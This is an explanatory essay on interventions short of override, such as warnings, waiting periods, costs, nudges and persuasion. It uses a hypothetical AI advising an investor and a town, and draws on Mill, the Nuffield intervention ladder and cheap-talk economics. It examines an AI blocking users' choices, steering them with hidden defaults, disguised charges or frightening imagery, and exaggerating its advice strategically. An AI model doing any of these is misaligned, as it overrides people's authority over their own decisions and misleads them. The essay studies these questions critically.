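# Graduated interventions short of override: warnings, delay, friction, cost and persuasion

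## Between standing aside and overriding a choice

A graduated intervention is an attempt to change someone's choice without taking the choice away. Examples include a warning, a compulsory wait before a contract takes effect, a form that takes an hour to fill in, a surcharge, and an argument against the choice. Governments, doctors, banks and parents often use such measures. Philosophers have mostly discussed them under the heading of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. The debate now also applies to AI systems that may come to judge many matters better than the people they serve.

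An AI may be more capable than the people around it and mean them well, while certain decisions remain theirs. If it foresees that one of those decisions will go badly, it could do nothing or intervene to change the outcome, but it also has many options between these two.

In one such decision, Ana, a competent adult with no dependants, plans to put her savings of 200,000 into a single venture that the AI thinks has a 90% chance of total loss. In another, a town's residents plan to vote to remove flood defences that the AI expects the town to need.

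The forecasts alone do not show that either choice is wrong. If Ana's venture has a 10% chance of success and would pay out more than 2 million if it succeeded, it is a favourable bet in expected money, though most people would still not stake everything they had on it. She may also care about the venture for reasons other than money. The AI may know the odds far better than she does and still not know what a 10% chance of success is worth to her. In the town, part of the problem is that removing the defences would also expose residents who do not want them removed.

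### Standing aside, overriding, and what they do to a choice

Abstention means not trying to change a person's choice. It differs from indifference because the AI might care a great deal about Ana's savings and still keep quiet.

Overriding a person's choice means blocking, reversing or replacing it, so that the outcome differs from the choice whatever they decide. The AI overrides Ana if it cancels the transfer she ordered, but not if it talks her out of the investment and she calls off the transfer herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* quotes the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who similarly defined force by what happens to a man however stubbornly he resists.

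Override takes away human agency, a person's power to settle what happens by their own decision. One check for agency is counterfactual dependence, which means that the outcome would have been different had the person decided differently. A person can get what they want without exercising agency. Suppose the AI would have moved Ana's savings into government bonds whatever she decided, and she happens to choose government bonds. She gets what she wanted, but her decision made no difference to the outcome.

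Autonomy concerns where a decision comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own, and not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. It differs from freedom, which is the ability to act without constraint. A prisoner can keep his convictions without being free to act on them, while a man whom a swindler has worked into a frenzy may be free to sign a cheque but is hardly governing himself. The same entry separates ideal autonomy, which few people if any attain, from basic autonomy, the minimal status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults. Ana has it, and she does not lose it by picking a bad investment.

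### Mill's bridge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes the interference will do them good. Help that someone has asked for is therefore not paternalism, and neither is stopping someone from harming third parties. An AI that kept the town's flood defences standing despite the vote would be protecting the outvoted minority and the children as well as the majority, so its reasons would be only partly paternalistic, whereas in Ana's case they would be entirely so.

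The best-known test case comes from *On Liberty* (1859), in which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that onlookers know to be unsafe. Mill held that if they had no time to warn him, they could pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the water. If harm was possible but not certain, Mill thought they should only warn him, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

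Grabbing a man who is about to cross a rotten bridge serves his own plan if he doesn't know the bridge is rotten and simply wants to reach the far bank. If he knows and has decided to take the risk, grabbing him puts the onlooker's judgement in place of his own. In practice, the onlooker can't tell which is the case just by watching him approach the bridge.

Soft paternalism responds to that difficulty by permitting interference only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's formula that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. So the onlooker may hold the man and tell him about the bridge, but must let go if he still wants to cross. Soft paternalism can therefore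 involve physical force, if only for a minute or two. Hard paternalism allows interference, at least sometimes, even with a choice known to be informed and voluntary. It can be as mild as a small tax on a risky pleasure.

Whether to stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge depends on whether he knows of the danger, how certain it is, whether there is time to tell him, and whether he is in a fit state to take it in. Considering these questions separately leaves room for steps short of stopping him. If he doesn't know of the danger, he needs a shouted warning. If he is too upset to think clearly, he may need to sit down for ten minutes before anyone asks him again whether he wants to cross.

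Mill's reasoning supports these milder steps more strongly in Ana's case than in the bridge case. She has yet to part with the money and the AI can reach her in seconds, so it will rarely lack time to warn her. A 90% chance of loss is also a danger, not a certainty. But part of Mill's argument weakens as forecasting improves. He left the decision to the man partly because the harm was uncertain, and an AI that was right 999 times in 1,000 would remove much of that uncertainty. Ana's claim to decide would then need another basis. It could rest on Mill's remark, in an earlier chapter, that a person's way of laying out his own existence is best "because it is his own mode". It could also rest on the difference between the man who knows the bridge is unsafe and the man who doesn't. If Ana has heard the forecast, believes it and goes ahead anyway, she is choosing knowingly, even if the loss is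 certain. A hard paternalist can accept all of this and still think that nearly certain ruin outweighs it.

### Nudges and threats

Nudging is another option besides warning and seizing. *What Is a Nudge?* reproduces Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's definition, in which a nudge is any aspect of the "choice architecture" (roughly, how someone lays out the options) that alters behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. The AI would be nudging Ana if it listed a savings account above the venture on her screen.

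A nudge influences a choice without a mandate or a fine, and the definition doesn't require that the person notice it. According to the encyclopedia's entry on paternalism, Sunstein's examples range from reminders and satellite navigation to subliminal messages urging people to eat healthy food. So if Ana learns that something is a nudge, she knows she can still choose otherwise, but not whether she would have noticed it.

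Coercion forces a choice by removing the acceptable alternatives or threatening to make them worse. In a somewhat simplified version of Robert Nozick's influential analysis, the coercer credibly threatens to bring about a consequence that would make an action less attractive than not taking it, and the other person holds back partly for that reason. An AI that ran all of Ana's affairs and threatened to freeze her other accounts if she invested would fit this description. Mere disapproval or wheedling is not coercion. Coercion also differs from override because a person under threat can still defy the threat and accept the consequences.

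### The trouble with both extremes

Abstention is attractive because it rules out bullying. But Ana may then lose all her savings, and the town may flood, when a sentence or two might have prevented it. Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poison without violating liberty, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. If the AI knows that the venture's accounts are false, it is just as hard to see how Ana could wish not to know. An AI that says nothing lets her take the risk in ignorance, like the first man walking onto the bridge.

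Silence can even be a form of interference. According to the encyclopedia's entry on paternalism, withholding information that a person has a right to have, as doctors once did with grave diagnoses, is a clear case of limiting that person's liberty or autonomy. Mill went further than most in arguing that society should leave people alone, but he thought advice, instruction and persuasion were proper responses to a choice that harms only the chooser.

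Overriding Ana's choice would save the money and the town, and the welfare case for doing so is stronger than it may look. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) finds that measures that preserve freedom of choice often have significant advantages over mandates and bans where people differ from one another, but that the case for mandates and bans grows stronger where all or most people err. A law has to treat Ana and the shrewd investor next door alike, whereas an AI that knows them both could block her transfer and let his through. Differences between people, a major reason for legislators to hold back, would therefore be a much weaker reason for such an AI to do so.

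Another objection to overriding Ana's choices is that she no longer decides. Kantian philosophers make the strongest version of this objection, arguing that to deny an adult the right to make her own decisions, however mistaken, is to treat her as a mere means to her own good. Even without accepting that view, one can see a problem that grows as the AI overrides her more often. Suppose Ana makes a hundred decisions in a domain that is supposedly hers, and the AI reverses seven of them. All hundred have then come out in a way the AI was willing to accept. She could still choose among the options it tolerated, which is worth something, but her decision had no effect wherever they disagreed about what was tolerable. If the AI overrides every choice it expects to end badly, she has only nominal control over the domain.

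The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold raise a similar worry in discussing AI safety. They argue that people want powerful machines to share human values but fall well short of those values themselves, so safety seems to require machines that are ethically better than their makers. Such machines would probably discourage lapses that people now take for granted, which raises the question of whether an AI that shared human values would have to enforce them. Price and Vold grant that losing the freedom to behave badly is often progress, and cite the end of slavery, of child labour in factories and of smoking in restaurants. But they doubt that people want to live within constraints too well placed to notice, in what they call "a well-curated moral zoo". They think a smaller version is already plausible, in which an AI that allocated a health system's resources might do so more fairly and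 efficiently than people can, but would take away some of the discretion that senior doctors now have.

Their examples of welcome restrictions all involve harm to other people, which Mill's principle never protected. The examples give some support to keeping the flood defences up against a majority vote, but none to fencing Ana in.

The problem gets harder when an AI's makers want it to do more than avoid harm. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose AI systems that actively support human flourishing. They ask when such a system might acceptably constrain, redirect or resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her longer-term good, and when doing so would unjustifiably infringe her liberty. They also ask who has the standing to define flourishing: individuals, communities, AI companies,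 democratic institutions or some combination. They leave these questions open.

They do offer a model, the lawyer or doctor who knows more than the client and guides her while she keeps the final choice. They call this "scaffolded autonomy". They distinguish guidance that a user has authorised, to bring her actions into line with her own higher-order goals, from goals that somebody else defines or enforces on her behalf. This distinction would help a lot if Ana had told the AI last year to hold her back from gambles like this one. It helps much less if she never did, or if she now withdraws the instruction and the AI has to work out whether to follow her past or present wishes. The town's case is even less clear, since the people who gave the instruction may not be the people voting today.

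### What an AI can do in between

Like a good lawyer, the AI has options between staying silent and overriding Ana's choice. It can give her information or warn her. It can impose a cooling-off period, either a fixed wait before the transfer goes through or a time afterwards in which she can undo it. It can add friction by requiring extra steps or effort, or it can attach a cost. It can also use rational persuasion, openly offering reasons and evidence that she is free to weigh and reject.

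These measures may not fit a single scale from mild to severe, such as the "intervention ladder" that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, created for public health policies. Ana, for example, might mind a small fee less than a relentless argument. Some of the measures can shade into manipulation, which philosophers define in several competing ways. And an AI that can escalate from one measure to the next at will may hold the kind of unchecked power that political philosophers call domination, even if it never uses that power.

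The test for each intervention is whether the outcome still depends on what the person decides, for reasons the person can see. An intervention can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. If the AI cancels Ana's transfer and explains why, she can see the reasons, but her decision makes no difference. If it searches ten thousand photographs for the one that will frighten her off and slips it into her morning news, she still decides, but she could not say what changed her mind.

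## Whether interventions can be ranked from mild to severe

An AI that could warn Ana, delay her, charge her or argue with her would need some way of telling which of these was mildest. Public health officials face the same problem when they choose between a leaflet about smoking, a tax on cigarettes and a ban. An influential tool for the purpose is the intervention ladder, which comes from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007), a report on when the state should act to keep people healthy. From the bottom up, with the report's own examples, the eight rungs are:

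1. Do nothing, or simply monitor the situation.
2. Provide information, as in a campaign to get people to walk more.
3. Enable choice, by building cycle lanes or offering a programme to help people stop smoking.
4. Change the default, so that a restaurant serves a healthier side dish unless the customer asks for chips.
5. Offer incentives, such as a tax break on bicycles for commuters.
6. Impose disincentives, such as a tax on cigarettes or a charge for driving into the city.
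7. Restrict choice, by taking unhealthy ingredients out of food or unhealthy food out of shops.
8. Eliminate choice, as in the compulsory isolation of patients with an infectious disease.

The higher the rung, the stronger the justification a policy maker needs. The Council wants officials to weigh the benefits to individuals and society against the loss of freedom, and to consider the economic costs. It also sets out a three-part test of proportionality: whether the goal is important enough, whether the measure will achieve it, and whether a less intrusive measure would be adequate.

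Most of what the AI could do about Ana's investment fits on this ladder. Telling her the odds belongs on rung 2, a surcharge on rung 6 and cancelling her transfer on rung 8. A compulsory wait is harder to place because it removes an option, but only for a few days.

Put as a formal argument, the reasoning behind the ladder runs roughly as follows:

1. Intervening in a choice costs the person some autonomy.
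2. The cost rises with each rung.
3. So anyone who intervenes should use the lowest rung that works.

Critics have attacked all three steps.

### Interventions that add to autonomy

Griffiths and West (2015), in *A balanced intervention ladder*, reject the first premise, that autonomy is greatest when nobody intervenes and falls with each step up the Council's ladder. They propose a two-sided ladder, on which an intervention can either increase or reduce autonomy. In their view, some interventions increase autonomy even if one accepts Mill's negative idea of liberty as freedom from interference, and not only on richer accounts of autonomy.

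A cycle lane sits one rung above information, but Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*, cannot see how it restricts anyone more than a leaflet does, since it gives people a choice they didn't have before. Incentives sit higher, on rung 5, but they can also give people a choice. In an example from Byskov (2019), *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, a subsidy lets people who could not otherwise afford a vaccine decide whether to have it. Adams (2017) similarly thinks that "low-agency" measures, which benefit people without drawing on their personal resources, help people to act on choices they already wish to make, though critics say that such measures constrain choice.

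In Ana's case too, if the venture's accounts are false, saying nothing (rung 1) leaves her with less autonomy than warning her (rung 2).

Byskov considers the defence that a subsidy still interferes with people's choices even if it also widens them, but finds it absurd to call people free to choose a vaccine they have no way of getting. A better defence is to read the ladder as ranking measures by how much they intrude. Mill's onlooker, who grabs a man about to step onto a rotten bridge, intrudes a great deal but may still be serving the man's own plans. On this reading, the order of the rungs could stay the same, but a low rung would no longer guarantee that a measure left the person's autonomy intact.

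The Council itself said that inaction needs a defence. If a government set no speed limits, people would die partly because of that decision. According to the report's foreword, about 2,000 people a year in Britain died of bovine tuberculosis in the 1930s, mostly after drinking raw milk, but parliament decided that the risk did not warrant a law on pasteurisation.

### The order of the rungs

The second premise requires each rung to be more severe than the one below it. Dawson finds problems with almost every rung. Monitoring a disease can take a lot of work, so it is not the same as doing nothing. Information is often what enables a choice, so rungs 2 and 3 overlap. He also argues that incentives and disincentives may be ways of changing a default. This is less convincing, because a default is what happens if a person does nothing, and a tax on cigarettes does not change that.

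Dawson's best example is the ranking of incentives below disincentives. If interference is objectionable because it pushes people in a particular direction, then paying smokers to quit pushes them just as taxing their tobacco does. He even doubts that a tobacco tax interferes with liberty, unless it makes tobacco too expensive for an average person to afford. Mill took nearly the opposite view. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health ten years on*, he thought that taxing stimulants such as alcohol solely to discourage their use was as impermissible as prohibiting them. He accepted such taxes only because a government has to raise money somehow and may as well tax things that do harm in excess. An AI that charged Ana for investing could not justify the charge this way, because it would not need the revenue.

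Ranking is also difficult because each rung covers a kind of measure, whatever its size. Surcharges of 20 and 150,000 on Ana's transfer would both belong on rung 6. The same charge can also affect people very differently. Byskov points out that heavy financial pressure effectively eliminates some options for people with little money. A flat fee of 2,000 would take 1% of Ana's savings, but all the savings of someone who had only 2,000.

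Options also differ in importance. Byskov distinguishes a quantitative reading of the ladder, based on how many options a measure leaves open, from a qualitative reading, based on which options it closes. He prefers the qualitative reading and draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who found it odd to say that a person choosing between "bad", "awful" and "gruesome" options is just as free as one choosing between good, excellent and superb ones. Losing the freedom to care for one's children is worse than losing a choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid. Isolation during an epidemic restricts a disabled person who depends on relatives for care more than it restricts someone who can manage alone.

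Byskov's reading is more plausible than counting, but it requires someone to decide which freedoms are valuable. He suggests that a ban on sugary drinks in public institutions might be acceptable, assuming that buying one is not a valuable choice in itself. An AI could likewise conclude that the freedom to lose one's savings has no value, block Ana's venture, and count nothing as lost. Byskov accepts that people value different freedoms according to their needs and circumstances. This could serve as a safeguard, but only if the AI goes by Ana's view of what matters to her rather than its own.

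### The lowest rung that works

The argument concludes with a version of the principle of the least restrictive means, also called the least restrictive alternative. Dawson traces the idea to American mental health law. Byskov credits the bioethicist James Childress and his colleagues with bringing it into public health, as part of a longer list of conditions. The principle applies only after officials have shown that a measure is effective, necessary and worth what it infringes. It then requires them to infringe as little as the goal allows.

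Dawson distinguishes two ways of applying the ladder, drawn from the work of Larry Gostin and Ross Upshur, two authorities on public health law and ethics. In Gostin's version, officials choose the measure that would best achieve their goal, and if several would do so equally well, they choose the least intrusive. In Upshur's version, they use more coercive methods only when less coercive ones have failed. *Spoonful of honey or a gallon of vinegar?*, a paper on vaccinating front-line health workers against COVID-19, uses Upshur's version.

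Going step by step makes sense when a failed step does little harm and leaves time for another. If the town's flood defences would take months to dismantle, someone who opposed the plan could publish the forecast, see whether public opinion changed, and then try something else. If a warning fails to stop Ana, she will transfer all her savings within seconds, so there may be no chance to try anything else.

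Dawson gives the example of a government worried about rising alcohol use. It might have good evidence that information will make no difference. A higher price might work but would fall hardest on the poor. Restricting choice through shorter opening hours and fewer places of sale might be both more effective and fairer. Officials who started at the bottom of the ladder would reach that policy only after several others had failed.

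Gostin's version avoids this problem, but Dawson objects that it doesn't fix the goal, so anyone who wants a harsher measure can choose a goal that only a harsher measure will achieve. This objection is decisive in Ana's case. If the goal is that she keeps her savings and she is determined to invest, the mildest step that works may be cancelling the transfer. If the goal is that she sees the odds before deciding, one clear warning is enough. The principle doesn't determine which goal is right, so an AI could always use the mildest step that would succeed and still get its way every time.

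Dawson also thinks that the ladder has led to bad policy. The British coalition government drew on it in a 2010 White Paper on public health in England and, in his account, used it to justify voluntary deals with industry and a reliance on information. In the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Council cited in white paper on public health*, the Council's director welcomed the government's attention to the subject. Dawson grants that the Council is not liable for what the government did, but he thinks it should have foreseen it. The Council says in its report that health, fairness and cost matter as well as freedom, but then offers a tool that ranks policies by freedom alone. In his view, the Council has to give up either that claim or the tool. He prefers to compare policy to a sound engineer's mixing desk, where turning up one value may mean adjusting the others.

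Byskov answers that the principle can carry an "all else being equal" clause, so that officials first weigh effectiveness, fairness and everything else, and prefer the less restrictive measure only if two are still tied. The Council's report supports a modest reading like this, describing the ladder as a way of comparing alternatives and "not a formulaic device". Three years before Byskov, Dawson had argued that all else is seldom equal in real policy. If so, the clause would rarely apply. He is probably right about governments, but an AI talking to one person, such as Ana, may have a dozen ways of telling her the same fact with much the same effect, so a rule for breaking ties would be useful to it every day.

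### Whose behaviour has to change

Paetkau (2024), in *Ladders and stairs*, objects that the ladder puts too much weight on personal responsibility and on changing individual behaviour. He argues that this focuses blame on individuals and obscures the failings of the systems around them. His main example is vaccine hesitancy. The objection could also apply to Ana's case. If the venture is a fraud, an AI that searches the rungs for something to do to Ana is treating her credulity as the problem, when it could report the fraud to a regulator.

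Measures lower on the ladder limit people's freedom less but require more effort from those who are to benefit, according to a blog post from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) at Oxford. A health warning helps those who read it and act on it, whereas a ban on smoking in public places protects everyone who goes there. The Nuffield Council's report had already noted that better-off people are more likely to take up health advice, so an information campaign can widen the gap between rich and poor. The measures that look mildest may therefore be the least helpful to the people who most need help.

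In the ladder's defence, several of its rungs already apply to businesses and surroundings, as when governments build cycle lanes or manufacturers take ingredients out of food. *Healthy eating interventions conducted in small restaurants and hot food takeaways*, a review that sorts its material by the ladder, includes measures aimed at businesses as well as customers. People who use the ladder therefore need not ignore systems, but they would still be ranking each measure by what it does to the individual's choices. Closing down a fraudulent venture would count as restricting Ana's options, even though hardly anyone, including Ana, would think of it as an imposition on her.

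### Six dimensions in place of one

Looking back after ten years, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that the ladder "remains a good tool that may need more rungs", along with more argument about where each belongs. It mentioned nudges, which some people find unacceptable because they manipulate, even though they don't prevent anyone from doing anything. More rungs would not address that objection, because a hidden nudge is not very coercive and a single scale of coerciveness can't also show that it is manipulative.

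The alternative is to score each measure on several dimensions and keep the scores separate. *Nudge strategies for behavior-based prevention and control of neglected tropical diseases* does something like this for 67 nudges, rating each one separately on long-run autonomy, how well it did against the alternatives, and trust between the people nudging and the people nudged. Forty-one of the nudges scored high on trust and 27 scored high on long-run autonomy, so at least 14 scored high on trust but not on autonomy.

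Six questions cover most of what Ana could object to in an AI's intervention. Does it remove any options? Does it require extra money, time or effort? Does she know about it and who is behind it? Does it work by giving her reasons? Can she undo its effects? How long does it last?

Suppose the AI is considering the following:

- **One warning:** it tells her once that it expects a 90% chance of total loss, and why.
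- **A month of argument:** it makes its case again every evening for a month.
- **An announced wait:** it tells her that the transfer will go through in two days.
- **An open tax:** it adds a charge of 4,000 and says that the charge is there to put her off.
- **A disguised tax:** it hides the same 4,000 in the price of the shares, so that she thinks the venture set it.
- **A hidden default:** it pre-selects a savings account as the destination for her money and doesn't mention it, though one tap would change it.

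In the table, 0 is the least intrusive score and 3 the most. The scores are rough judgements.

| Intervention | Options removed | Cost added | Lack of openness | Lack of appeal to reasons | Difficulty of undoing | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A month of argument | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| An announced wait | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An open tax | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
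| A disguised tax | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A hidden default | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The open tax and the hidden default have no natural order. The tax costs Ana more and is harder to undo, because she doesn't get the 4,000 back. The default is worse on openness, on appeal to reasons and on duration, since it stays in place until she notices it. The scores add up to 6 for the tax and 10 for the default, but a plain sum gives every dimension the same weight. If cost counts four times as much as each of the others, the tax scores 12 and the default still scores 10, so the order reverses. There is also no reason to think that a step from 0 to 1 means the same in every column. Someone who barely notices 4,000 but hates being steered would rather have the tax, while someone short of money might well prefer the default.

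Other comparisons don't depend on how the dimensions are weighted. The disguised tax is more intrusive than the open tax because it is worse on two dimensions and better on none. The single warning is milder than everything else in the table. If an AI froze Ana's investments for a year, blamed a technical fault and charged her 20,000 to lift the freeze, that would be worse than the announced wait on all six dimensions.

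The six interventions form a partial order, in which one is milder than another if it is no worse on any dimension and better on at least one. Only 6 of the 15 possible pairs can be ranked this way, whereas a ladder would rank all of them. Even this partial ranking rules out some choices. For example, if an open tax would work, the AI has no good reason to disguise it.

The Council's demand for justification also still applies, in a more specific form. An AI that picks the hidden default has to defend hiding it, and pointing out that the default is free and easy to reverse doesn't do that. An AI that picks the tax has to defend the cost. An AI that stays silent has to defend that choice too. Silence would score 0 in every column, just as the warning does, because the table measures only intrusion and has no positive side like the one Griffiths and West propose. The case for warning Ana is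 that it tells her something she would otherwise not know.

When neither of two measures is clearly milder, someone has to decide how much each dimension matters. In Ana's case, the AI can ask her whether she would rather pay a charge or have the AI rearrange her screen, preferably before she has a particular investment in mind. The town's residents would probably disagree, so they would need a way to settle the question among themselves before the AI could act on their answer.

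## Information and warnings

In the comparison above, telling Ana once that she would probably lose her money was the mildest measure. But the word "warning" covers several things. The AI could give her facts, such as that nine in ten comparable ventures lose everything. It could warn her, adding a recommendation by saying that the odds are poor and it thinks she should keep her money. Or it could alarm her, adding emotion to make sure she is deterred, such as by showing her a film of bailiffs emptying a bankrupt investor's flat.

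Information and warnings can be hard to tell apart in practice. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings*, point out that a notice listing a product's dangers without its benefits tends to act as a nudge against it. Even a number alone can have this effect. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration told food manufacturers to print the grams of trans fat on their labels. Campaigns had taught shoppers that trans fat was bad, but few knew how much was a lot, so the number worked as a warning. Likewise, if the AI mentions odds to Ana only when it disapproves of what she is doing, she will take any figure it gives her as advice.

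In 2012 an American court ruled on colour pictures that the FDA had ordered for cigarette packs. The FDA argued that the pictures illustrated facts, and tobacco companies replied that they were there to provoke emotion. The court found that they did not serve to inform. But in a four-week trial reported in *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers* (Evans, Peters and colleagues, 2015), graphic labels made smokers think as well as feel. A frightening image may still amount to manipulation even if it prompts thought.

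Facts and warnings usually leave Ana's agency intact because she still decides what happens to the money. They usually leave her autonomy intact too, since she can check the facts and disregard the recommendation. Exceptions can occur even when everything the AI tells her is true.

### When true information does not help

Mill thought that no buyer of poison could wish to stay ignorant of the danger, but people do refuse other kinds of knowledge. Some adults with a parent who had Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, choose not to take the genetic test. Ana might say that she knows the venture is unlikely to succeed and doesn't want to hear a percentage while she tries to make it work. If the AI tells her anyway, it overrides a decision about how she runs her own life, though a smaller one than the decision to invest.

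Robinson and colleagues include this kind of harm in a formula for the total payoff T of a warning about a product:

T = B_N·m₁ + W_N·m₂ + B_P·m₃ + W_P·m₄

Each m is the number of people in a group. The first group would be better off without the product and give it up. The second group would also be better off without it, but keep using it and are now more anxious. The third group give up something that was good for them. The fourth group are right to keep using it, but enjoy it less. Only the first term is positive. If Ana has good reasons for her gamble and would go ahead whatever the forecast, she belongs in the fourth group, and the warning only makes her miserable.

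The AI could ask whether she wants to hear what it knows, but "I know something about this venture that you may want to know" is already a warning. It would do better to ask her, before it has any bad news, what she wants to be told. If she declined to hear the odds while assuming that the accounts were honest, her refusal would not cover being told that they are false.

Repetition is another exception. A second warning may be useful if Ana was distracted during the first. But she learns nothing new from the tenth, and if she gives in, it may be to stop the nagging rather than because of the forecast, even though the outcome still depends on her decision. The AI has grounds to repeat itself when the facts have changed or when she has clearly misunderstood them.

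The AI could also tell Ana too much. Robinson and colleagues note that American companies going public list so many risk factors that investors can hardly pick out the major ones. If the AI gave Ana a list of forty true risks, with the false accounts at number 31, it would have disclosed everything but taught her little. It can therefore also steer her by choosing which true facts to put first.

### Why Ana might not believe a better-informed adviser

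If the AI avoids all these mistakes and gives Ana one clear warning, she may still discount it. She could be right to, even though the AI knows far more than she does. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why in 1982 with a model of "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot verify.

Suppose the danger of the venture is a number ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The AI knows ω, but Ana doesn't. She chooses a level of caution a between 0 and 1, such as the share of her savings that she keeps out of the venture. If she knew the danger, she would set a = ω, keeping back 30% at a danger of 0.3. The AI's preferred level is b higher. Ana's loss is (a − ω)² and the AI's is (a − ω − b)².

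Suppose b = 0.1 and Ana believes whatever number the AI gives her. When the danger is 0.5, the AI wants her to keep back 60%, so it reports 0.6. If Ana foresees this and subtracts 0.1, the AI does better by reporting 0.7. She then subtracts more, and precise numbers no longer give her any information about the danger.

Vague messages can survive because moving from one to the next changes Ana's behaviour by so much that a small exaggeration is no longer possible. Suppose the AI says "low" when the danger is below some cut t and "high" when it is above. Ana assumes the average in each case, so she chooses t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". For the AI to have no reason to lie, it must be indifferent between the two messages when the danger is exactly t. Its ideal at that point, t + b, must then lie halfway between her two responses:

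t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, so t = 1/2 − 2b

When b = 0.1, the cutoff between "low" and "high" is 0.3. Ana holds back 15% of her savings when she hears "low" and 65% when she hears "high". When the danger is 0.3, the AI would prefer that she hold back 40%, which is equally far from both.

Finer messages are not credible at this level of disagreement. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the general condition, which works out as 2bN(N − 1) < 1 for N different messages. Three messages require b below 1/12, and even at b = 0.01 the limit is seven. As b rises, the cut moves down, reaching zero at b = 0.25. At that value and above, the AI would say "high" whatever it knew, and Ana would learn nothing.

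The messages are also vaguest when the danger is greatest, because Ana suspects exaggeration there. At b = 0.1, "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. If the true danger is 0.9, she keeps back only 65% and puts 70,000 into the venture. She would put in 20,000 if she could believe the exact figure.

This leaves both of them worse off than full honesty would. Ana's average loss is about 0.031 instead of zero, and the AI's is about 0.041 instead of 0.01, so the AI would gain from being unable to exaggerate. These are the smallest losses they can achieve with cheap talk. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium as well, in which the listener ignores every message and the adviser has no reason to send a useful one.

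Today's language models reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight of them in the adviser's position, telling each one the state, its bias and the payoffs, and collected 39,569 responses. The models mostly reported the true state plus their own bias, a consistent exaggeration that a listener could subtract. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models scored about 0.82 at a bias of b = 0.12, while the theory allows 0.18. Instructing them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Some could work out the vaguer strategy when told how many messages the theory allowed, so those models did not lack the ability.

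This is mildly reassuring, but the payoffs existed only in the prompt, and nobody had trained the models to influence a listener. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) models an adviser that does learn from such rewards. When its interests differ from the listener's, it never settles on a stable language. In simulations it keeps inflating its messages at low and middling levels, where they remain highly informative, and uses a single message for everything above a threshold, so it too is least precise about the greatest dangers. Both sides still do better than in Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium. But the model assumes that the listener always knows the adviser's current strategy, which would be hard for Ana.

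### Why regulators ban products they could label

Unlike Crawford and Sobel's adviser, the AI can also block the transfer. The economist Robin Hanson studied government regulators, who can likewise both warn and block. In *The "Would Have Banned" Label* (1996), he proposed that regulators stop banning products that harm only their users and instead mark them with a skull and crossbones or a dead cat. Consumers would learn as much from the label as from a ban, and they could still buy the product. Why, then, do regulators ban products?

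*Warning Labels as Cheap-Talk*, first worked out in the doctoral thesis *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, assumes that a regulator knows the quality of a product and consumers don't. Quality and consumption each vary along a single scale. Both sides are rational, and labels cost nothing. The regulator's interests differ slightly from the consumers', perhaps because an industry has some influence over the regulator or because the market is not fully competitive. Voters judge regulators by outcomes and don't remember particular labels, so they don't directly punish a regulator for a misleading one.

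The labels are then cheap talk, and consumers discount them. When a product is very bad, the regulator knows that even the harshest label will not deter consumers enough, so it bans the product. Consumers come to expect this and treat anything still on sale as tolerable. That weakens the harshest label further, so the regulator bans more products.

The effect is large in Ana's case. If b stays at 0.1 and the AI can block the transfer, which sets her caution to 1, then in the most informative equilibrium it blocks whenever the danger is above 0.56, or 44% of the time. If Ana knew the danger herself, the AI would block only above 0.8, or 20% of the time. Its strongest warning now covers dangers from 0.08 to 0.56, because Ana reasons that the AI would have stopped her if the venture were more dangerous. She therefore keeps back 32% of her savings, about half as much as she did after the strongest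 warning when the AI could only talk. Even at b = 0.01, the AI blocks about 14% of the time, compared with 2% if she were informed.

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes his main theorem, which concerns an adviser who wants more of an activity than the listener does, such as an employer who would like staff to drink more coffee. Both the adviser and the listener do better on average if the adviser has no power to ban, so the adviser would give up that power in advance if it could. The table gives the average losses in Ana's case for an AI that wants more caution than she does and for one that wants less.

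| What the AI wants | Can it block? | How often it blocks | Ana's average loss | The AI's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 more caution than Ana | No | Never | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.1 more caution than Ana | Yes | 44% | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 less caution than Ana | No | Never | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.1 less caution than Ana | Yes | 20% | 0.045 | 0.059 |

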